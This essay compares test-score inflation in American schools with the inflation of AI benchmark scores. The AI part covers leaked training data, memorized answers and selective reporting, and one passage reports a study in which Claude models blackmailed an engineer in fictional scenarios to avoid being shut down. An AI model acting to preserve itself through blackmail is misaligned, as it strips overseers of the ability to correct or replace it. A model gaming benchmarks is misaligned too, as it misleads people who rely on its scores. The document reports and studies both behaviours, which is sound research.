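Kentucky's students did make some real progress. Their average fourth-grade NAEP reading score rose from 211.6 in 1994 to 217.5 in 1998, a gain too large to put down to chance. However, the state had excluded more students with disabilities or limited English from the 1998 test (8.9% of all students, up from 3.9%), and leaving out weak readers raises the average. Lauress Wise used KIRIS results to estimate how the excluded students would have scored, and concluded that the gain was as large as the original figures had suggested (Hoff, 1999, *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant*).

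The most famous case was Texas, where students had to pass the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS) to graduate. The scores also affected how teachers and principals were evaluated, and sometimes how much they were paid. Scores rose so much that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000), a paper from the research organization RAND, compared the TAAS gains with gains on NAEP.

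Between 1994 and 1998, Texas fourth-graders' reading scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the TAAS, depending on the ethnic group, but by only about 0.13 to 0.15 on NAEP, where the country as a whole improved by a similar amount. A standard deviation measures how spread out students' scores are, and a gain of 0.4 would take a student from the 50th percentile to about the 66th. On the TAAS, Texas also appeared to be narrowing the gap between black and white students. By 1998, that gap was about half as large as the one on NAEP, which had slightly widened.

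In fourth-grade mathematics, Texas did better than the rest of the country on NAEP too, with gains of 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations over four years. Students had clearly improved, but their gains on the TAAS were larger and may have exaggerated the improvement.

*RAND versus RAND*, an article in the journal Education Next, argues that larger gains on the TAAS are unsurprising because the test was aligned with the Texas curriculum. Klein and colleagues question how much reading and mathematics in Texas could differ from the same subjects elsewhere. The article's objection has some force because two tests never cover exactly the same material, so a gap between them can reflect real learning that only one of them measures.

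Klein and colleagues also had evidence that is harder to explain in this way. They gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools, a few weeks after the TAAS. Students who did well on the TAAS tended to do well on the other tests. When the researchers compared schools' average scores, though, the relationship disappeared:

| Tests compared | Correlation across students | Correlation across schools |
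|---|---|---|
| Open-ended mathematics and multiple-choice science | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| TAAS mathematics and open-ended mathematics | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| TAAS mathematics and TAAS reading | 0.81 | 0.85 |

Correlations usually rise when researchers average scores over whole schools, because much of the random error in individual scores cancels out. They would fall if some schools prepared much harder for the TAAS than others, because preparation would raise a school's average without changing which of its students were strongest. Alignment with the state curriculum cannot easily explain the pattern, because all 20 schools were supposed to follow the same curriculum.

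Klein and colleagues were reluctant to draw firm conclusions from twenty schools in one part of Texas, a small and unrepresentative sample. With so few schools, the true correlation could still be 0.4 when the measured one is 0.02, though it is very unlikely to be 0.78. They recommended "audit testing", in which a state periodically gives an outside test to check the gains on its own test.

### Which questions improved in Chicago

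Comparing two tests can show that a gain is narrow, but not what students learned. Jacob (2002), in *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, looked at answers to individual questions in Chicago. In 1996–97, the city began requiring students in third, sixth and eighth grade to reach a minimum score on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills before moving up a grade. Schools where fewer than 15% of students reached the national norm in reading went on probation, and their teachers could lose their jobs.

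Scores rose sharply. Jacob compared Chicago with other large Midwestern cities that had no such policy, and estimated that the policy raised scores by about 0.35 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.25 in reading. But Chicago's students also took a state test with a similar format and lower stakes. Scores on that test had already been rising and kept rising, with no comparable jump after the policy began.

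Jacob compared the math results of students who took the same version of the Iowa test before and after the change. The share of correct answers rose by 3.9 percentage points on questions about computation and basic number concepts, which are common on the Iowa test. It rose by only 1.7 points on questions that required estimation, interpreting data or solving word problems. Results on word problems with several steps improved little or not at all.

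Chicago's students therefore did get better at computation, but the rise in their overall score overstated their improvement in mathematics as a whole.

In reading, students improved about equally on all types of question, but much more on questions near the end of the test. Correct answers rose by 3.6 points in the first fifth of the test and by 6.7 points in the last fifth, after adjusting for difficulty. Jacob attributes this to "stamina", meaning that students who used to give up now kept going. Random guessing could explain at most 10–15% of the overall gains. The earlier scores may therefore have been too low, since more effort can raise scores without improving reading ability.

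Schools also changed what they taught and whom they tested. Scores in science and social studies, which didn't count, rose only a quarter to a half as much as those in reading and mathematics. The share of students in special education rose from 11.6% to 13.9%, and many of these students' scores didn't count towards the school's result.

### How preparation inflates a score

The Chicago case shows several ways scores can rise more than ability does. *Toward a framework for validating gains under high-stakes conditions* (Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton, 2001) classifies forms of test preparation by how likely they are to produce meaningful or inflated gains. Cheating is the clearest case of inflation, because students learn nothing when a teacher changes their wrong answers. Shifting class time towards tested material is harder to judge, because students do learn something from it.

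An invented example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a mathematics curriculum has 100 topics of equal importance, and the state test covers the same 20 every year. Students know half of the material, both on the test and off it. Their teachers then spend more time on the 20 tested topics, and students come to know 80% of that material. Because there is less time for everything else, their knowledge of the other 80 topics falls to 45%. Their knowledge of the whole curriculum is now

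$$0.2 \times 80\% + 0.8 \times 45\% = 52\%.$$

The test score has gone up by 30 percentage points, while knowledge of the curriculum has gone up by two. An audit test detects this inflation by testing a new random selection of the 100 topics, on which the average score would be about 52%.

All 20 topics in the example belong to the curriculum, so the test is perfectly aligned with it. *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores* (Koretz, 2005) mainly argues that alignment cannot by itself prevent inflation. The problem lies in what the test leaves out. In *What Does Educational Testing Really Tell Us?*, an interview with the education blogger Eduwonkette (2008), Koretz compares a test to a political poll, which uses a small sample to estimate the opinions of a population. The poll works well as long as nobody treats the sample differently from everyone else. If a campaign knew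 which thousand voters the pollsters would call, it could win them over and still lose the election.

Koretz adds that score inflation requires teachers to be able to predict something about the next test. Usually they can, because tests tend to repeat not only topics but also formats, styles of question and ways of scoring. Coaching exploits these incidental features. If a state's test always shows right triangles with the right angle at the bottom left, students may learn to find the longest side by its position in the picture. They would do well on the test but fail on a triangle drawn any other way. Texas released its TAAS questions after each test, and the next year's version looked much the same.

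Tying a test more closely to a detailed list of standards can make this worse, because teachers then focus on the particular way the list presents each skill. Future employers and universities will not present problems in the same way. Koretz quotes the measurement researcher Audrey Qualls, who argued that gains are real only if students can perform well when confronted with "unfamiliar particulars".

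In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed, while discussing British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people rely on it for control. This observation, now called Goodhart's law, is better known in a later wording: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". At about the same time, the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, the more they will corrupt it and the more it will distort the activity it is meant to monitor. Campbell gave school tests as an example.

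Campbell's law is broader than Goodhart's because it covers damage to the activity being measured as well as to the measure. In Chicago, the Iowa test became a less accurate measure of students' mathematics skills, and schools also paid less attention to science and put more students in special education. Neither law predicts how large these effects will be, and some researchers think high stakes are not the cause.

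### Was it cheating?

Cannell himself blamed dishonesty. School districts often bought the tests, gave them to their own students and sometimes scored them. They could look at the questions beforehand and use the same version year after year. Phelps (2010), in *The Source of Lake Wobegon [updated]*, argues that Cannell was right and that education researchers ignored the evidence of poor test security in order to blame high-stakes testing.

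Phelps points out that all but one of the tests in Cannell's surveys had no direct consequences for students, teachers or schools. If their scores were inflated anyway, inflation cannot have required high stakes in that sense. Koretz uses a much broader definition. He told the education magazine Tes that a test is high-stakes if teachers think its scores are what will matter for them. Phelps objects that this would include almost every test a school system gives. His objection to the label is reasonable, but he and Koretz agree that people will inflate scores without formal rewards or punishments.

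To compare causes of score inflation, Phelps used Cannell's data to estimate how far each state's scores were above the national average, then subtracted how far above average its students scored on NAEP. The difference is a rough measure of inflation.

| States | Average excess (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| With high-stakes tests | 11.4 |
| Without high-stakes tests | 8.2 |
| Lax test security | 10.6 |
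| Moderate security | 9.7 |
| Tight security | 8.9 |

Phelps concludes that the data offer little support for the usual view, because the difference between states with and without high-stakes tests is not statistically significant. But that difference is nearly twice as large as the one between states with lax and tight security, and lax security is the explanation Phelps prefers. Half of the states lacked the necessary data, so these figures cannot settle the matter.

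*How manipulating test scores affects school accountability and student achievement*, a review published by IZA World of Labor, describes substantial cheating in Chicago and manipulation of scores on the Regents exams. But Jacob reports that cheating could explain only an extremely small part of Chicago's gains, even though it increased after the new policy began. Cheating is also a poor explanation for the 1991 study's results. If teachers had leaked questions or corrected answers on the official test, scores should have fallen on the parallel form, but they didn't.

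Phelps also argues that coaching has little effect. A review of 21 studies of preparation courses for the SAT, the American university entrance test, found average gains of 0.09 standard deviations in the verbal section and 0.16 in mathematics. These gains are modest, but a commercial course typically lasts a few weeks, while a school can rearrange a year's lessons around a test, as Chicago's pattern of improvement suggests its schools did.

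### Do high-stakes and low-stakes tests agree?

Greene, Winters and Forster (2003), in *Testing High Stakes Tests*, defend high-stakes tests with data from 5,587 schools in two states and seven school districts. Students there took both a high-stakes test and a commercial test with few or no consequences. Schools' scores on the two tests had an average correlation of 0.88. Greene and colleagues conclude that the stakes do not distort information about how well students are doing.

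A high correlation cannot rule out inflation, because a change that affects all schools equally does not alter the correlation. If coaching raised every school's high-stakes score by ten points, the schools' ranking and the correlation would stay the same. Greene and colleagues remove such changes even before they calculate the correlation, because they measure each school's score relative to its state or district average. They also acknowledge that family background affects scores on both tests, which makes the results agree more closely.

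They therefore looked at yearly gains as well, since background changes little from one year to the next. The average correlation between gains on the two tests was only 0.45, and it varied widely:

| School system | Correlation of scores | Correlation of yearly gains |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Boston | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| Virginia | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Chicago | 0.88 | −0.02 |

A low correlation between gains doesn't prove inflation either. Each gain is the difference between two imperfect scores, so it contains the errors of both, and the students in a grade change every year. The Chicago study compared grades that took the same Iowa test, some with promotion at stake and some without. But the reading scores of all grades from three to eight counted towards a school's probation, so the test wasn't truly low-stakes for any of them.

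The Florida result is harder to dismiss because the state had perhaps the most aggressive system in the country, offering students at repeatedly failing schools vouchers to go elsewhere. Even so, schools that improved more than others on the state test also tended to improve more on the low-stakes test. Some inflation could still have affected all schools alike, but the differences in how much schools improved seem to have been largely real.

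Outside tests also show some real gains nationally. A National Academies study of school accountability programmes found that average gains shrank to about 0.08 standard deviations when researchers used outside tests such as NAEP (reported in Education Week, 2011). That would move a student from the 50th percentile to the 53rd.

### Fifteen years of state and national trends

The most comprehensive comparison is *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, May 2026), which covers two-year trends on state tests and NAEP between 2009 and 2024, for reading and mathematics in grades 4 and 8. It excludes the period around the pandemic and cases in which a state had changed its test or the scores needed to reach each level, leaving 628 pairs of trends.

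On average, the state trend was higher by 0.045 standard deviations per two years (0.049 since 2015), roughly half the gap earlier studies found in selected states. In four of the six periods, the gap was between 0.04 and 0.06. It disappeared in 2011–13 and reached 0.085 in 2013–15, when few states had kept the same test.

If a difference of 0.05 continued for ten years, a state would report about a quarter of a standard deviation more progress than NAEP. The researchers do not claim that all of this is inflation. Some of it could be real progress on parts of the state curriculum that NAEP doesn't cover.

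The paper gives different figures for how closely the two trends agree. The abstract puts the correlation at about 0.47 since 2009 and 0.61 since 2015, while the introduction gives a range from 0.6 to 0.9. Both are estimates of the correlation between the true trends, after removing random error:

$$r = \frac{\tau_{NS}}{\sqrt{\tau_N\,\tau_S}}.$$

Here $\tau_N$ and $\tau_S$ are the variances of the true trends on NAEP and the state tests, which measure how much these trends differ from state to state. The covariance $\tau_{NS}$ measures how much the two trends vary together. The more error in the state results, the smaller the true variance $\tau_S$ must be, and the higher the correlation.

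The abstract's figures are based on the assumption that linking error and discretization error in the state results are negligible. Each year's test contains new questions, so test designers repeat a few old ones to put different years on the same scale. An unlucky choice of repeated questions causes linking error, which shifts the results for the whole state even if every student takes the test. Discretization error arises because the researchers had to estimate average scores from the number of students in a few broad categories, and because the underlying test scores were coarse.

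For the years since 2015, the abstract's assumption gives

$$r = \frac{0.00168}{\sqrt{0.00101 \times 0.00746}} \approx 0.61.$$

The researchers then assumed different amounts of error. The largest amount reduced $\tau_S$ from 0.00746 to 0.00369 and left the covariance unchanged, which raised the correlation to 0.87. The introduction's range therefore applies only to the years since 2015, and its upper end depends on the assumed amount of error. There is almost certainly some error, so 0.61 is probably too low for those years.

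The average gap between state and NAEP trends stays at about 0.05 under all of these assumptions. However, the gap differs so much between states that subtracting this average from a state's reported gain does not recover its NAEP trend. Reardon and colleagues estimate that if a state's own test shows 0.1 standard deviations more progress than the average state's, the best guess is that its true NAEP gain is only about 0.02 above average.

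## Are AI benchmark scores inflated in the same way?

American schools had good reason to prepare for state tests but little reason to prepare for NAEP. AI developers likewise have good reason to prepare for the benchmarks that customers and journalists look at, and they choose what their models train on. Each of the main ways schools inflated scores has a counterpart in AI development, but the evidence is much better for some counterparts than for others.

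| In schools | In AI development | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Students see the questions in advance | Test questions and answers enter the training data | Strong that it happens, weaker on how much it raises scores |
| Teachers drill the tested material | Developers train on tasks that resemble the benchmark | One clear experiment, on conduct and not on capability |
| Teachers coach students in a test's format and style | Developers tune a model to a benchmark's format | Indirect |
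| Schools change which students' scores count | Developers choose which scores to publish | Strong that choices differ, almost none on what developers leave out |

### Questions in the training data

Contamination is easiest to demonstrate in a base model, which has been trained to continue text but not to act as an assistant. Testers usually show such a model a few solved examples and a new question, and stop it once it has answered. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, let four Chinese base models keep writing. Some produced the next questions in the test set, in order and with the correct answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base also reproduced a misspelling ("examble") from the original.

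The researchers looked for such copies on 20 benchmarks. They counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced the full question, any answer options and the correct answer without being given any of them in the prompt. They then recalculated each model's scores, marking every leaked question wrong.

| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
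| Leaked: HumanEval (programming) | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| Leaked: OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| Leaked: GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| Leaked: GPQA (difficult science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| Average score, 20 benchmarks | 78.0 | 79.9 | 80.0 | 85.2 |
| Average with leaked questions marked wrong | 76.5 | 78.6 | 75.0 | 68.6 |

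ERNIE drops from first place to last. A model probably couldn't produce complete copies without having trained on the questions. The exception is WinoGrande, a benchmark of paired sentences that differ by one word, so a model given one can work out the other. All four models "leaked" about 13% of it. A model that produces no copies may still have trained on the questions.

The lower averages show how much of a score comes from leaked questions, but they don't estimate ability, because marking a leaked question wrong assumes that the model could not have solved it. ERNIE's GSM8K score falls from 91.2% to 17.2%, but with 80.1% of the questions leaked, the most it could have scored was 19.9%. It therefore correctly answered about 86% of the questions it did not recite, compared with about 92% of those it did. On OpenBookQA, the figures are 97% and 99%. These gaps are small, though they may understate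 the problem, since the remaining questions were probably in the training data too. The drop of 16.6 points in ERNIE's average is the most that the leaks Qin and colleagues detected could have inflated its original average.

Leaked benchmarks may inflate scores less in some models than in others. *The Contamination Paradox* reports that scores rise with the number of copies of a benchmark in the training data. But Bordt and colleagues (2025) found little or no effect in "overtrained" models, which have trained on an unusually large amount of text for their size, as leading models usually have.

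With an audit test, evaluators don't have to guess how a model would have done without the leak. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote GSM1k, a new set of problems designed to match GSM8K, and found that some models did worse on it than on GSM8K. Those models are long out of date, but the method is the same one Koretz used when he brought back a district's old test.

Finished models also show signs of contamination. Terminal-Bench gives a model tasks on a command line, then checks the results with tests the model can't see while it works. One task is to harmonize a melody in the style of a Bach chorale, with no vocal ranges given in the instructions. When Qin and colleagues prompted Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it included all four ranges that the hidden tests check. While solving 63 tasks normally, it stated hidden requirements in nine of them, compared with one for its predecessor,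 Kimi K3.

These counts come from an automatic judge, and a good musician could guess sensible vocal ranges. The earlier experiment that Qin and colleagues were repeating is harder to explain by guessing. In that experiment, Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task to contradict a hidden rule, and the model kept following the rule.

### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. A model must repair the code, and succeeds if its repair passes tests that the model can't see. OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024 as a cleaned-up version of an older one, and developers widely used it to compare models' coding ability. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on it and advised others to do the same.

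The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were to blame. It had at least six software engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. The most common fault was a test that required a detail the task didn't mention. One test, for example, required a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct repair that used another name would fail. Other tests checked for features that were not part of the task.

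The faulty tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark (82 of 500). A model that solved every other task and none of these would score about 84%, so the leading models had little room left to raise their scores by programming better.

Models could still improve their scores by remembering the answers, and this contamination was OpenAI's other reason for dropping the benchmark. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. Because GPT-5 had the answers, a separate model checked the strongest cases to make sure it had not revealed too much. Each of the three models could reproduce the original repair, or exact details of the task's wording, for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did this for one task when given only the task's ID number.

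The faulty tests also increased the advantage a model could get from contamination. A model that has seen the original repair may know an arbitrary function name that a programmer would have little chance of guessing. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task description didn't specify, and GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the project had added this parameter around version 4.1.

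OpenAI's study shows that the benchmark had become unreliable at high scores, but it did not estimate how many points contamination had added to any model's score. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination there. It later audited SWE-bench Pro and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken.

### Training on similar tasks

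Teachers who have never seen a test can still drill students on questions like the ones they expect. The AI counterpart is training on tasks that resemble those in a benchmark without copying them. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) study one version of this, "soft contamination", in which the training data contain near-duplicates of test questions.

The clearest experiment on look-alike training tested models' behavior rather than their capabilities. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to stop Anthropic's Claude models from actions such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The test put a model in fictional situations where it could achieve its goal by unethical means. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these situations.

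They then trained the model on about 10,000 similar situations in which the assistant behaved well, which reduced the rate only to 15%. Examples in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%, and a training set nearly three times as large reduced it to about 1%. Training on similar situations therefore almost eliminated the problem on this test, but it did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits.

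Another training set was closer to teaching than to drilling. In its examples, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice, so the assistant itself is never tempted. This set worked as well on the original test as the largest set of look-alike cases, with one twenty-eighth as much text, and it also improved audit results. The experiment used older models from one company, and good conduct may not generalize in the same way as coding skill. Still, the experiment shows that training can greatly improve a test score without changing an audit score.

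For capabilities, the best evidence comes from altering familiar tasks. MaxxBench, by Lo and Lo, takes 89 tasks from the coding benchmark DeepSWE and changes the requirements or the starting code. Some changes are as minor as requiring lowercase filenames. When Qin and colleagues compared the two versions, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 75.8% on the original tasks and 62.5% on the altered ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 83.8% on the original tasks and 68.0% on the altered ones.

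A programmer who could do the original tasks would have no trouble with lowercase filenames, so drops of this size suggest that the models had adapted to particular details. However, some of the altered tasks may be harder. Leaked tasks, training on similar tasks and tuning to a format would also all lower the score on altered tasks, so the comparison cannot show which of them caused the drop. Evidence for tuning to a format is especially thin. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to exploit the answer options in multiple-choice tests, which proves that such tuning is possible, but not that developers do it.

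### Choosing which scores to publish

Chicago's schools put more students in special education, where many of their scores didn't count. An AI developer always tests the same model but can similarly choose which benchmarks to report.

Suppose two models are equally good, and each has an even chance of scoring higher on any given benchmark. If their developers run 20 benchmarks, each model will score higher on about ten. Each developer can publish only the results where its model won. Every number in both announcements will be correct, but readers of either one will think its model is clearly better.

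Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected the 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when they announced 139 models in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% appeared only in the announcements of a single developer. The most popular, the mathematics competition AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements analysed. Even when developers used the same benchmark, they disagreed about what it measured. LiveCodeBench tests coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that mentioned it presented it that way, and others listed it under headings such as "reasoning".

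Criticism of a benchmark seemed to have little effect. In July 2025, the research organization FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam had answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60% of the announcements that mentioned the exam came out after that report.

Baack and colleagues saw only what developers chose to highlight, so they cannot say which results developers obtained but left out. They also excluded the more technical documents that often accompany a release. Some of the variety in reported tests arises because their sample includes models that generate images, audio or video, which need different tests. The study shows that readers often cannot compare models from their announcements, but it does not show that developers are hiding bad results.

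### How much of a gain is real?

With scores on both a public benchmark and an audit test, an evaluator can estimate how much of an improvement generalizes. Suppose an old model scores 50% on each. Its successor scores 75% on the public benchmark and 60% on the audit, so the public score has risen by 25 points and the audit score by 10. The share of the gain that did not generalize is

$$\frac{25-10}{25} = \frac{15}{25} = 60\%.$$

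This calculation makes sense only if a point represents the same improvement on both tests. It may not if the audit is harder. In the Rasch model, which Truong and colleagues used to find faulty questions, a given improvement in ability multiplies the odds of a right answer by the same factor on every question. Going from 50% to 75% triples the odds, from 1:1 to 3:1. On a much harder audit where the old model scored 6%, tripling the odds would take the new one to about 16%. The public score would again have risen by 25 points and the audit score by 10, but this time the improvement would have generalized completely.

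Both tests in the first example started at 50%, which helps. Their scales could still differ if only one test allowed guessing, or if a few faulty questions limited the highest possible score on one of them.

The evaluator must also use the same elicitation (prompts, tools, time and number of attempts) for both tests. If the new model had ten attempts at each public task but only one at each audit task, part of the gap would come from the extra attempts. The research group Epoch AI points out that running a benchmark involves so many choices that any two scores are hard to compare. Published scores often come from a developer's own set-up, so rerunning both models on both tests is safer than combining a published score with a new audit.

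If all these conditions hold, the 15 points are a gain that did not carry over to the audit. They may still include some real learning, because a model could have become much better at a type of problem that only the public benchmark contains. The audit should therefore cover whatever people want to infer from the public score.

The MaxxBench results compare one model's scores on two versions of a test, so this formula does not apply to them. To estimate how much of a *gain* generalized, an evaluator would also need an earlier model's scores on both versions.

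### Putting the audit inside the test

According to *Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 16* (2026), evidence that a test was valid when the stakes were low is not enough to justify using its scores when the stakes are high. A benchmark that was sound when new therefore needs further audits once developers compete on it.

But separate audit tests have drawbacks. Koretz and Béguin (2010), in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, note that a suitable one often doesn't exist. NAEP, for example, covers only three grades, and not every year. An audit test also usually has a different scale from the main test, and students may not try as hard on it. They propose mixing audit questions into the main test instead, so that students would answer both kinds on the same day under the same conditions.

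To decide what an audit question should look like, they break a test down into elements. These include topics, but also incidental features, such as always drawing graphs with a positive slope. If the score $\zeta$ depends on a student's performance $\pi_i$ on each element $i$, they define the element's effective test weight as

$$\lambda_i = \frac{\partial \zeta}{\partial \pi_i},$$

which is how much the score changes when performance on that element changes. Each element also has an inference weight, which is how much it matters for what people want to know. A topic that never comes up in the test has a test weight of zero, but its inference weight may be large. Skill at handling a particular question format is the reverse.

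Teachers who want higher scores will emphasize topics according to their weight on the test. Koretz and Béguin therefore suggest adding content audit items, which cover important topics that the test usually leaves out, and style audit items, which cover the usual topics without the usual incidental features. For example, questions about Pythagoras' theorem tend to have whole-number answers, and a test-preparation book in Massachusetts advised students to memorize the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13. A style audit item would have an answer that isn't a whole number and let students use a calculator, so they could solve it with the theorem but not with the memorized ratios.

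In *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (2016), Koretz, Jennings and colleagues tested whether audit questions would detect score inflation in New York State's mathematics tests. They already knew that scores were inflated, because eighth-grade scores had improved nearly seven times as much on the state test as on NAEP over roughly the same period.

The researchers looked at whether the gap between scores on the two kinds of question was larger for students whose teachers had the most reason to coach them, especially those who had narrowly missed the passing score the year before. Comparing the scores alone would not have been enough, because the audit questions might have been harder for everyone. The gap was larger for these students in many of the trials, but several showed no such difference. Some trials had as few as four audit questions per student, so they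 could easily have missed a real effect.

Something similar could work for AI models. A coding benchmark might keep most of its tasks from one edition to the next, add some with unfamiliar requirements or from unfamiliar kinds of project, and report the two scores separately. Unlike New York, evaluators could also give the new tasks to an older model that had finished training before the benchmark existed, to find out how hard they are for a test-taker that cannot have prepared. After one or two uses, developers might be able to predict the audit tasks too, and evaluators would have to write new ones.

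### Private tests and fresh questions

Most benchmark builders who worry about contamination choose one of two simpler remedies, keeping the questions secret or replacing them regularly. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied which features help a benchmark stay useful. They call a benchmark saturated when the leading models' scores are too close together to tell the models apart, and they measure saturation with the index

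$$S = e^{-R^2}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE}.$$

Here $s_1$ and $s_5$ are the best and fifth-best scores, and $SE$ is the standard error of the difference between them. The index is close to 1 when the difference is small compared with $SE$. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the top five scores were between 98.2% and 99.2%, which gives an index of 0.92. Of the 60 benchmarks in the study, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the researchers count as high.

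Public and private benchmarks were about equally saturated, though only eight of the 60 were private. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age. But benchmarks written by crowdworkers tended to be older, and the researchers warn that age may still explain part of the difference. When they analysed all the features together, the most consistent predictors of saturation were a benchmark's age and a small number of questions.

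The share of saturated benchmarks also depends heavily on how the researchers estimate error. They treat a test with $n$ questions as if it had only $\sqrt{n}$, so that very large benchmarks don't dominate the results. The 500 questions in MATH-500, for example, count as about 22. Counting all 500 would reduce its index from 0.92 to 0.14, in the "low" category. The ranking from most to least saturated is similar either way (correlation 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks stay in the same category. The study is therefore better evidence of which benchmarks are more saturated than of how many are saturated.

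Keeping test questions secret can still help against inflation by preventing leaks. The study does not rule this out, because it did not measure how accurate the scores were. Scores can also bunch together at the top because the leading models have all mastered the task, which secrecy would not prevent. Secrecy has limits, because developers can train on similar tasks once they know roughly what a test contains.

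Regularly replacing questions limits the damage from leaks, since a leaked question soon drops out of use. But developers can still prepare for new questions if the format and style stay the same, as Texas schools did when each year's test looked much like the last. LiveBench gets new questions regularly, and it was among the most saturated benchmarks in the study, with an index of 0.99. Its top models all scored about 79%, so they seem to have stalled at the same level without mastering the test. New questions may also be easier or harder than the old ones, which makes it difficult to tell whether a higher score means a better model. Self-monitoring tests reduce this problem by keeping most questions the same.

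### Memorizing and learning

Leaked questions are a bigger worry for AI models than they were in the school studies. A student who has glanced at a test may remember a few questions, but ERNIE, after answering one OpenBookQA question, wrote out 15 more in the same response, and 14 of them matched the originals exactly. However, researchers can check for memorized questions by making a model continue a text for as long as they like, which they can't do with a student.

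Models also differ from students in how much they have to give up in order to prepare. In the invented curriculum of 100 topics, drilling the 20 tested ones came at the expense of the other 80. A developer can often add training on one thing without cutting back on another. Suppose a model's knowledge of the tested topics rose from 50% to 80%, as the students' did, but its knowledge of the others stayed at 50%. Its knowledge of the whole curriculum would then be

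$$0.2 \times 80\% + 0.8 \times 50\% = 56\%.$$

That is a gain of six points, compared with two for the students. But the test score would still have risen by 30 points, so most of that rise would be inflation even though the model had lost nothing.

If the developer trained the model on all 100 topics until it knew 80% of each, the test score and the model's knowledge would both rise by 30 points. The score would not be inflated, even if the developer only wanted to do well on the test. Similarly, a company that trains a model on bugs from thousands of varied projects may be teaching it to program, whatever benchmark the company has in mind. Evaluators can check by testing the model on kinds of projects that were not in the training data.

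## Do realistic tasks measure ability better?

In the late 1980s, many American school reformers wanted to replace conventional tests with tasks worth doing for their own sake. The education consultant Grant Wiggins became their best-known advocate.

In *The Case for Authentic Assessment*, Wiggins (1990) calls an assessment authentic when it directly examines how students perform on "worthy intellectual tasks". Conventional tests use proxies, which are simple, quick questions from which testers hope to infer how students would do on those tasks. Wiggins thought that if a school wants its students to run experiments or revise a story until it works for the reader, it should test them on doing that. He also thought students should have time to plan and revise, and should have to justify their answers.

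Wiggins had an unusual view of teaching to the test. He argued that if a test consists of valuable work, teachers can tell students what is coming and prepare them for it without making the results less valid. A musician knows which pieces are on the programme for a recital, and a lawyer knows which case is coming to court. Rehearsing makes both of them better at their work.

Wiggins defined authentic tests as representative challenges within a discipline. Many teachers took "authentic" to mean practical, but in a later post, *What is "authentic assessment"?*, he wrote that he had deliberately avoided that meaning. A representative challenge may be neither hands-on nor drawn from everyday life, and a hands-on task can be inauthentic.

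His favourite example is pure mathematics. Pythagoras' theorem states that if a right triangle has short sides $a$ and $b$ and a long side $c$, the squares drawn on the short sides have the same total area as the square on the long side. Students must find out whether the shapes have to be squares. They don't. If all three shapes have the same proportions, the area of each is some constant $k$ times the square of its side, so

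$$ka^2 + kb^2 = k(a^2+b^2) = kc^2.$$

Semicircles work, and so do rhombuses if all three have the same angles. Mathematicians often look for a more general version of a known result, so the task is authentic in Wiggins's sense. But it only tests the ability to generalize in someone who doesn't already know the answer. Euclid proved this generalization more than two thousand years ago, and a language model has probably trained on it many times.

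Wiggins estimated that authentic tests cost about $2 per student to score, compared with one cent for multiple choice, and suggested testing only a sample of students if money was short. He also thought conventional tests were probably adequate for merely monitoring performance. Much of his argument was about how tests affect learning, so it applies only partly to AI benchmarks used to compare finished models.

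### What later writers meant by "authentic"

Frey, Schmitt and Allen (2012), in *Defining Authentic Classroom Assessment*, collected 109 publications that defined the term and found nine features in the definitions. The table lists six, with the share of publications that included each.

| Feature | Publications about schools | Publications about college and job training |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic task or setting | 60% | 48% |
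| Several measures, or a portfolio of work | 53% | 52% |
| Scoring criteria that students know or help to write | 47% | 32% |
| Results used to improve learning | 31% | 28% |
| Complex thinking | 30% | 28% |
| Students must defend their work | 15% | 20% |

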